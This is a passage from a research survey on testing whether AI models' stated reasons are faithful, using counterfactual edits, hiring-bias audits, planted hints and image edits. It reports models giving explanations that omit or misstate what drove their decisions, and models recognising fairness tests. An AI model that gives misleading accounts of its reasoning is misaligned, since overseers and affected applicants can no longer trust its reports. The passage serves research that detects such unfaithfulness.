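$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Half the credit therefore goes to an input that the function never uses. If the analyst breaks the correlation by varying $x_1$ while holding $x_2$ at 1, $x_2$ correctly gets no credit. But this requires evaluating the function at $(0, 1)$, a combination that never occurs.

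That is harmless when someone has written down the function, but not necessarily when the function is a trained model. If the two inputs are always equal in the training data, the rules $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 x_2$ give identical outputs on it, so the data cannot favour one rule over another. At $(1, 0)$, the first rule gives 1 and the others give 0. Janzing and colleagues' approach would correctly report what the model does there, but Hase and colleagues' argument implies that this behaviour could be an accident of training.

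*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argued that the two ways of assigning credit answer different questions. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model used, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug's effect wants an explanation that is true to the data and gives credit to every informative gene, including those her model ignored.

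To test this, they let loan applicants reset up to ten features to the average, starting with those that an explanation ranked highest. Rankings that broke correlations lowered the predicted risk of default much more than rankings that respected them. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the rankings that respected correlations found more of the 40. The loan result was almost guaranteed, because the winning ranking is based on resetting one feature and leaving the rest alone. The loan model was also simple and applied the same weights to every input, however odd, whereas a language model may not treat odd inputs the same way as ordinary ones.

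*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that both choices have drawbacks. Respecting correlations requires a further model of how the features are related, while breaking correlations produces off-distribution inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) nonetheless presents the two choices as answers to different questions.

A model's stated reason is a claim about the model, so a tester should not count age as an influence on the decision merely because it correlates with experience. Janzing and colleagues' approach is suitable in that respect. But the stated reason is also a claim about an ordinary decision, and the model's response to an impossible applicant is evidence about that decision only if the model handles impossible and ordinary applicants in the same way.

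### Counterfactuals drawn from real data

Mayne and colleagues avoid contradictory edits by taking counterfactuals from existing data instead of editing the input. They turn each row of a data table, such as a set of medical records or census returns, into a short description. One describes an employee's age, job, pay and commute, and the model has to predict whether he will leave the company. The counterfactual is a neighbour, meaning another row from the same table that differs in at most two features. The researchers grouped numbers into bands to make neighbours more common, and they skipped any row with fewer than ten.

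They then ask whether the explanation helps to predict the model's decision about the neighbour. A second model, the predictor, sees the original case, the first model's answer and the neighbouring case. It guesses what the first model will say about the neighbour, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the predictor's accuracies without and with the explanation, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

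$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The NSG is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation achieves. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations were useful on average. They also contained something specific to the model that wrote them, since the NSG fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points when the researchers substituted an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

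Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. About 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model, though some of the predictors might have guessed wrong anyway. In one case, a self-driving car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

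Real neighbours make it harder to tell which factor mattered. When predicting incomes from census data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer when a person's race and marital status were different, though its explanation had mentioned neither. The explanation was incomplete, but we can't tell from this comparison whether it omitted race, marital status or both. Mayne and colleagues regard changing two features as an advantage, because a single change cannot reveal reasoning that depends on a combination. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict behaviour, but for testing one cited factor, the neighbour has the same problem as an edit that changes several factors at once.

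The realism of these tests is limited in other ways. Skipping rows with few neighbours leaves out unusual people. Two of the seven datasets, the synthetic employee data and the program-generated car dilemmas, do not come from records of real cases. Even the real records reach the model in a fixed template that lists a patient's characteristics in bands, which is not how a doctor would describe a patient.

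### When the model can see the comparison

A model that receives one résumé has nothing to compare it with. If a tester puts four résumés that differ only in the applicant's name in the same prompt, the model can easily guess the purpose of the test.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked a result from Martin Lukk's study of charitable aid, in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. They used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and varied the applicants' names. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asking for ratings from 1 to 5, yes-or-no decisions, and rankings of four candidates.

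None of the study's 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. In hiring, the models approved Black and white applicants at rates that differed by only 0.2 percentage points. For rankings in lending and triage, however, the study could not rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk had reported.

When four candidates had the same profile but names that suggested four different races, the models ranked them equally every time, which the instructions allowed. They did the same when all the names suggested the same race and the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The ties are therefore not evidence that the models were hiding a racial preference, and these rankings can't be used to measure one.

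Vohra and Ravikiran then showed each model its own request in a new session and asked what it was for. When choosing from a list of options, the models always identified the rankings of identical profiles under different races as a test of fairness. When answering in their own words, they did so 89% of the time. They never volunteered this when the request contained only one application, so a tester is much less likely to reveal the test by sending each version of a résumé separately. The study can't be used to tell whether recognising a test changes a model's decisions, because the rankings that the models recognised were also the ones in which they had only names to distinguish the candidates.

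To disguise the comparison, the researchers gave the four candidates profiles of different quality. Across many rankings, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place on the list. Being listed first raised candidates by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the data do not establish that order matters more than race or sex. But a tester who always listed the white applicant first could easily mistake an effect of order for one of race.

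### Bias that simple prompts did not show

A model can also look unbiased when tested with a simple prompt and biased with a more realistic one. In both their simple and their realistic prompts, Karvonen and Marks told models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants was about two percentage points or less in the four open models. When they added Meta's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for Mistral Small rose to 11 points in favour of Black applicants.

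The same details produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page caused the gaps, but they stayed about the same size when that language was deleted.

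Realism itself may not have been the cause, because the added details changed several things about the task. A stricter standard, for instance, can expose a small preference if it puts more applicants near the cut-off, or hide one if it puts nearly everyone below it. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost every candidate under the top-10% rule, so Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that comparison. Even their fuller prompts usually lacked the detailed job description that a real employer would have.

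Vohra and Ravikiran's results do not refute these findings. They tested newer models, most of them with reasoning switched off, and used short prompts that named no employer and allowed only a number as the answer. The two studies together therefore cannot show whether newer models have lost the bias or whether the short prompts failed to bring it out.

### Isolation against realism

The more cleanly an edit isolates a factor, the less natural the result may be. Suppose the rejected applicant graduated four years ago and has two years of relevant experience. Raising only the experience, to eight years, isolates that factor but conflicts with the graduation date. Moving the graduation date back as well removes the conflict but makes the applicant seem older. Substituting a real applicant with eight years of experience gives a believable résumé, but one that also differs in employers, education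 and style.

A smaller edit, from two years to four, could be clean and believable. But it is a weaker test, because if the decision stays the same, two more years may not have been enough to change it.

The conflict comes from ties between the factor and other facts in the text, so some kinds of realism avoid it. Karvonen and Marks made the hiring task more realistic without losing control over the comparison, because they still changed only the name.

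A tester can also stop trying to isolate an attribute in each prompt and instead isolate its effect by averaging over many prompts, as Vohra and Ravikiran did in their disguised rankings. This takes more data. With 150 sets of hiring candidates, their 95% confidence interval for the gap between Black and white applicants was −0.090 to 0.134 positions. Adding 600 more sets narrowed it to −0.044 to 0.060.

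The averaging works only if the design is balanced. In a smaller experiment with reworded instructions, the researchers accidentally assigned weaker applications to Black names, which reintroduced the confounding that a matched pair rules out. Applications with Black names had an average rating of 3.01, compared with 3.43 for white names. This looked like a large bias caused by the new wording, but the same applications had already averaged 2.96 and 3.39 under the original instructions. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the new wording changed the racial gap by only 0.01 standard deviations.

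### Checking an input before relying on it

Researchers can screen edited texts by having a person or another model rate their plausibility. In a separate part of their study, Purkayastha and colleagues asked models to make small clinical changes to a case so that a different answer became correct. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models under test, rated the plausibility of most of these changes, and no clinician checked its ratings. Even an expert's rating would only show whether such a patient could exist. The model might still handle the description differently from an ordinary one.

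The probability that a model assigns to a text is a more direct measure of how unusual the text is to that model. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the average log-probability is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A lower value means a more surprising text, but a contradiction may barely lower it. If an impossible date makes one token in a 500-token résumé 100 times less likely, the average log-probability falls by only $\log(100)/500$, or about 0.009. Replacing Emily with a rare name could lower it just as much without making the résumé less coherent. Looking only at the tokens near the edit would make the contradiction easier to see, but would not distinguish it from the rare name. Like the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this check requires access to the model's probabilities.

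It is easy to ask a model whether an input is a test, but the answer depends heavily on how the question is asked. Vohra and Ravikiran also ran disguised rankings in which all four names suggested the same race and sex. When models chose from a list of answers, they called 74% of these rankings tests of fairness, compared with 5% when they answered in their own words. The list may have suggested the answer, while the open question may miss suspicions that a model doesn't volunteer. Both questions came after the decision and in a new session, so the answers show what a model can infer when asked, not what influenced it at the time.

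Mayne and colleagues looked for such suspicions in the explanations themselves. In six of more than 145,000 explanations, at least one of three judging models found clear signs that the model giving the explanation knew the scenario was artificial. In four of these, Gemini 3 Pro had recognised a well-known diabetes dataset. The low count is only weak evidence that models rarely notice artificial scenarios, because a model can leave a suspicion out of its explanation, just as it can leave out the applicant's race.

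## When an edit can show that a stated reason is false

Even a realistic edit that changes only the intended factor may not settle whether a model's explanation is true. If the decision stays the same, the model may still have used the reason it gave, and if the decision changes, the model may not have hidden anything. The tester usually needs a second edit to find out.

### Planted hints

The usual test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, where Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) designed questions to draw out unfaithful explanations. They added a hint to some questions, such as a suggested answer, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the hint when it had changed the answer. They also took ambiguous questions about social stereotypes and added weak evidence about each person, such as what that person was doing. Models then cited this evidence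 to justify answers they had chosen by stereotype.

Hints make clean tests because the factor being tested is exactly what the edit adds or removes. But they may reveal little about ordinary decisions, where nobody knows the cause in advance. Karvonen and colleagues point to a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints but by only two on ordinary benchmark questions.

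Later work also showed that grading methods can give different results on whether a model has acknowledged a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. For hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion, a grader based on Claude Sonnet found an acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while another automated method found one in 97.3%. Among five kinds of hint, these ranked fourth by acknowledgement rate with the Sonnet grader and first with the other method.

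An explanation that cites the hint can also be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues gave models moral dilemmas in which the user also stated an opinion, and kept only answers that agreed with it. They showed these exchanges to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked why the model had answered as it did. Opus cited the user's opinion every time, although by design the opinion had made a difference in only half of the cases.

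### When the decision stays the same

Suppose a company's model accepts any applicant who has five years' experience or a referral from an employee. It accepts an applicant who has both, and cites her experience. A tester deletes the experience, and the model still accepts her because the referral is enough by itself. This result doesn't show that the model ignored her experience. Under the rule, five years' experience is also enough, as the model's explanation implied.

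A decision is overdetermined when more than one reason is sufficient for it. Write $Y(e,r)$ for the decision, where $e$ and $r$ are 1 if the applicant has the experience and the referral. Deleting either one has no effect, but deleting both does:

$$Y(0,1) - Y(1,1) = 0, \qquad Y(1,0) - Y(1,1) = 0, \qquad Y(0,0) - Y(1,1) = -1$$

Two other rules would also have accepted this applicant:

| Applicant has | Either is enough | Only experience counts | Only a referral counts |
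|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Referral only | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Experience only | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Neither | Reject | Reject | Reject |

After deleting the experience, the tester knows that the model does not rely on experience alone. She does not yet know whether either qualification is enough or only the referral counts. The model's explanation is true in the one case and false in the other. To find out, she should restore the experience and delete the referral. If the model still accepts the applicant, experience was sufficient, and the explanation was true but left out the referral. If the model rejects her, the explanation was false. (Deleting both checks that the model doesn't simply accept everyone.)

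*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same structure inside a model. An input of 0 or 1 passes to two internal components, A and B, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If a researcher switches off B, A alone reproduces the model's behaviour, and if they switch off A, B alone does too. The two accounts are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help, but setting one component separately does. If the input is 0 and the researcher forces B to 1, the output becomes 1, which could not happen if only A mattered. The equivalent for a résumé is to start with an applicant who has neither qualification and add one.

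The problem also affects tests that delete steps from a model's written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) notes that if a model can reach its answer by several independent routes, deleting one step may leave the other routes intact. The reasoning then looks decorative even if the model used it.

A reason can also contribute to a decision without being sufficient for it. Suppose a model accepts scores of 60 or more, and experience contributes 15 points to an applicant's score of 90. Deleting her experience lowers the score to 75, so the model still accepts her. The tester could detect the contribution by asking for the score, or by using an applicant nearer the 60-point cut-off.

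Small samples can also hide a change. In their six original pain cases, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended strong opioids.

### Facts the model can still infer

An edit can delete a sentence without deleting the information in it. For example, the job dates can still reveal the experience stated in a deleted summary. In one of Matton and colleagues' edits, GPT-4o was supposed to hide a patient's gender, but it deleted "man" and left "he" and "his". If the diagnosis stayed the same after that edit, we would learn almost nothing about whether the model being tested used the patient's gender.

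Removing the name from a résumé may not hide the applicant's background either. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 de-identified résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and varied only a section called "Additional Information". Its descriptions of community work, activities and interests suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, with cues that ranged from explicit to subtle. Every résumé listed English as the only language. Nine open-weight models identified the intended background in 75.7% of cases. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but their accuracy with subtle cues ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, depending on the model.

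So if a tester deletes the name and the decision stays the same, race may still have played a part. But she can't assume that the model used race just because it could infer it. When Chen and Xiao had models score the résumés for suitability, any shared difference between minority and Anglo applicants was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. The yes-or-no shortlisting decisions were less informative, because every applicant met all the mandatory requirements and most models shortlisted everyone.

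Deleting the whole section would remove these cues but also make the résumé less complete. When models had to choose between a résumé with the section and the same résumé without it, they chose the fuller one about 65% of the time if the section gave no clue to background, and 59% to 63% of the time if it did. The preference was weak, since seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time when they were allowed to. Still, replacing the section with one of similar length that suggests a different background would be safer. To check whether a deletion worked, the tester can also ask the model to guess the deleted fact from the edited text.

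### When the decision changes

Suppose a model accepts applicants if it counts at least five years of their experience as relevant. A résumé lists six years in government. When the name is Emily, the model counts all six years. When the name is Lakisha, it counts only four and rejects her, citing limited relevant experience. The tester swaps the names, sees the decision flip, and concludes that the model rejected Lakisha because of her name and made up the reason about experience.

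But the model did use experience. Let $x$ be the years listed, $n$ the name, and $q(x,n)$ the years that the model credits. The rule is

$$Y = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad q(x,n) \ge 5$$

The name affects the decision only by changing $q$, the factor the model cited. A different model might credit both applicants with six years, reject Lakisha because of her name and then give a false reason. The name swap would give the same result for both models.

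To tell them apart, the tester could add a sentence to both résumés saying that all six years involved the same duties as the new job. If the gap closes, the name was probably affecting how the model read the experience. If the gap remains, the name may have had another effect, or the model may have discounted the new sentence too. She could also ask the model how many relevant years each applicant has, but the number it gives may not be the one it used.

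### False or incomplete

Whether Lakisha's explanation is false or only incomplete depends on what it implies. It implies that more experience would have helped her, which is true, because the model would have counted seven and a half years as five and accepted her. But most readers would also take it to mean that the model would have rejected anyone with the same experience, which is false, because it accepted Emily.

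The explanation seems incomplete as an account of how the model decided, and false if it claims that the same standard applied to everyone. The omission matters in either case, because Lakisha might spend another 18 months gaining experience that Emily did not need.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the same distinction to argue that a model's written reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful when it omits a hint. As evidence, it samples many pieces of reasoning for each question and measures how often at least one in a group mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, at least one did so nearly 90% of the time for Gemma 3 4B with groups of 16, while the rates for the other two models stayed below 50%.

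This is weak evidence about any single explanation. If each explanation mentions the hint with a probability of only 13%, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A rejected applicant gets one explanation, which in this example would leave out the hint 87% of the time. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but not that the explanation it gave was adequate.

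### Explanations of ordinary behaviour

An explanation is easy to classify when someone has written down the rule, but with a real model the tester has only the results of her edits. Karvonen and colleagues used such results to build their August 2026 evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 read models' responses to thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, flagged unexpected behaviour, and investigated each case with about 10 to 15 edits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same yes-or-no question about every response in an investigation, so the rates before and after each edit were comparable.

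Each investigation produced an explanation and up to four claims, each predicting that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers labelled each claim true or false using the 50-point and 15-point thresholds described earlier, and left out edits whose effects fell between them. The false claims are plausible because Opus had selected those edits as worth trying. The researchers did not treat the explanations as correct answers, since a convincing explanation can miss a cause.

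The thresholds make the true labels more reliable than the false ones. With 30 responses to each version and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

The 95% margin of error is therefore about 25 points either way, though it is smaller for rates near 0% or 100%. An observed change of 50 points is good evidence of a real change of at least 25, but an observed change of 15 is compatible with a real change of 40. Karvonen and colleagues had another agent repeat each edit from a description and kept only the claims it could reproduce, roughly 90% of them. They also removed claims whose edits had changed several factors at once.

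Opus 4.8 then read the original exchange and each claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. For claims about Gemma-3-27B's behaviour, it gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one about 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 82% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79%. Tools that read Gemma's internal activity did not improve these scores.

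The models' own explanations did not help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave five other models the exchanges along with explanations written by two Qwen models. The five predicted the effects of edits no better with the explanations than without them, unless the Qwen models had first been specially trained. Mayne and colleagues got better results with neighbouring cases from real data, perhaps because their models were classifying structured descriptions rather than making odd mistakes in open-ended conversations.

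### How broadly to read a cited reason

Karvonen and colleagues' random-number function shows how much depends on the way a tester describes a cause. Gemma-3-27B treated "max" as the function's upper limit, although the code only multiplied by it. Suppose Gemma had explained that the parameter names misled it. There are many ways to change the names, and the researchers tried several:

| Parameter names | Approximate error rate |
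|---|---|
| max, min (original) | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

Changing the names to "upper" and "lower" would have lowered the error rate by 30 points, which would neither confirm nor rule out a claim that the names were the reason. Changing them to "a" and "b" would have lowered it by more than 80. The explanation that best fits all the results is that Gemma mostly made the error when the two names together suggested the limits of a range, which is narrower than "the parameter names". The surrounding code did not cause the error, because the error rate was 93% when the function appeared alone. The rate was still 73% when a comment explained what the parameters did.

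The tester should therefore choose edits that test what the model's explanation implies. If names that suggest limits caused Gemma's error, as its explanation states, the error should persist with "upper" and "lower" and mostly disappear with "multiplier" and "offset". If a hiring model's stated reason is limited experience, the tester should try several ways of adding experience, and also a similar edit that adds none, such as a longer description of the same job. One edit that fails to change the decision cannot refute such a broad reason. A reason as broad as "overall fit" covers almost any edit, so no result would count against it.

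An edit can also reveal a missing reason without testing the stated one. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and called the show "a big hit" in its reasoning. When the researchers moved the show to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. They conclude that the show's position mattered most, not its fame. The edit shows that position mattered, which Qwen left out of its reasoning, but it didn't change the show's fame. Putting an obscure show first would be a better test of the reason Qwen gave. If Qwen chose that show just as often, fame probably had little to do with its choice.

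### When cited facts are linked

Explanations often cite several facts, and changing one can affect the others. This has come up in tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) use a language model to pick out the visual details that a model's explanation cites. An image editor alters those details, and the model under test answers again. In this first version of the method, they expected the output to change whenever the editor altered a detail that the model had cited as decisive.

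*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement and accepts an unchanged answer if the rest of the image still supports it. For example, if a model's explanation for identifying a car cites the headlights, tyres and windscreen, the model can give the same answer after the editor removes the headlights, as long as its new explanation doesn't still cite them. This avoids wrongly failing a model that had more than one sufficient reason for its answer. But the method doesn't check whether the model had used the headlights, so a model that recognised the car only by its tyres could also pass, just as a hiring model that counts only referrals can appear to have used experience.

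When an explanation cites two details, Ding and colleagues plan both edits together and make them one after the other, so that the second is compatible with the first. If the first edit removes an object, the second can't change its colour. In one driving scene, the editor turns a red traffic light green, then replaces a grey car in the intersection with a red bicycle that someone is holding upright.

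Such a chain can reveal overdetermination. If a model would stop for either a red light or an obstacle, its answer might stay the same after the first edit and change only when a second edit clears the road. But the chain tests only one order, so it doesn't show what the model would do if the obstacle disappeared and the light stayed red. To isolate the effect of the second edit, the tester must compare the second edited image with the first, not with the original. In this scene, even that comparison would combine several changes, because the edit alters the vehicle's type and colour and adds a person.

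Software checks that each edit changes more than 10% of the pixels in the target area and fewer than 30% of those elsewhere. An edit can still pass with large changes to the background, and the check doesn't show whether an edit in the right place changed one detail or several.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the six models tested on 300 pairs of images and questions, with 0.60, where 1 means the answer and explanation always fitted the edited image. The others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. A low score does not always mean the original reason was false. One model cited a racket's strings as the reason for its answer, and cited them again after the editor had replaced them with a solid surface. It may have ignored the strings both times, or it may have used them the first time and misread the edited image. Ding and colleagues regard a failure as evidence of a gap in faithfulness, and a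 pass as showing only that the test found no inconsistency.

Matton and colleagues edit one concept at a time and measure its effect. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these effects and how often the model's explanations cite each concept. The score can be high even when the explanations omit a concept that had an effect. On the bake-sale question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 although its explanations almost never cited the men's wealth, which had an effect of 0.28. The correlation stayed high because the explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.37.

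The concepts sometimes overlapped. For a question about two friends, GPT-4o listed three separate concepts: how the friends viewed their sexual orientation, how open-minded they were and how dedicated they were to their identity. But the question described their views only in terms of open-mindedness and dedication. In another question, GPT-4o was supposed to swap the races of a Black man and a white woman, but it also swapped their sexes.

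Matton and colleagues suggest that future work could handle correlated concepts by editing several at once. This would also catch overdetermination. Under the rule that accepts either experience or a referral, deleting only one of them doesn't change the decision when both are present, so an honest explanation that cited both would seem to cite two reasons with no effect unless the tester also deleted them together. But the number of responses needed grows quickly. One of their medical questions has nine concepts, which make 36 pairs, and testing every pair at their rate of 50 responses per version would take 1,800 extra responses. And if two concepts can't vary separately, editing them together can't show which one mattered.

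### Choosing the next edit

The table lists the main possible results of testing a hiring model's explanation and the edits that would help a tester interpret each one.

| Result | Tempting conclusion | Rival explanations | Next edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a cited factor leaves the decision the same | The model did not use the reason it gave | Another reason was sufficient; the model inferred the deleted fact; the applicant was far from the cut-off | Restore the cited factor and delete the other reason; remove the remaining clues; use a borderline applicant |
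| Changing a cited factor changes the decision | The stated reason is true | The edit also changed another factor, improved the wording or created a contradiction | Change the factor in a different way; paraphrase a similar amount of text |
| Changing an uncited factor changes the decision | The model hid its real reason | The edit changed how the model read a cited factor; the new name also suggested a different class; the model reacted to the new wording | State in both versions what the experience involved; swap names that differ in class but not race; swap names that suggest the same race and class |
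| Changing an uncited factor leaves the decision the same | The factor played no part | The model missed the signal, or inferred the factor from other clues; another reason settled the decision | Use a stronger signal; change the other clues too; use a borderline applicant |
| Deleting either of two reasons has no effect, but deleting both does | Either reason was sufficient | The two deletions together made the résumé too short or incoherent | Replace both passages with irrelevant material of the same length |
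| The model cites a fact again after the tester has deleted it | The model made up the reason | The model inferred the fact from the rest of the text, or misread the edited version | Remove the remaining clues, then ask the model about that fact alone |
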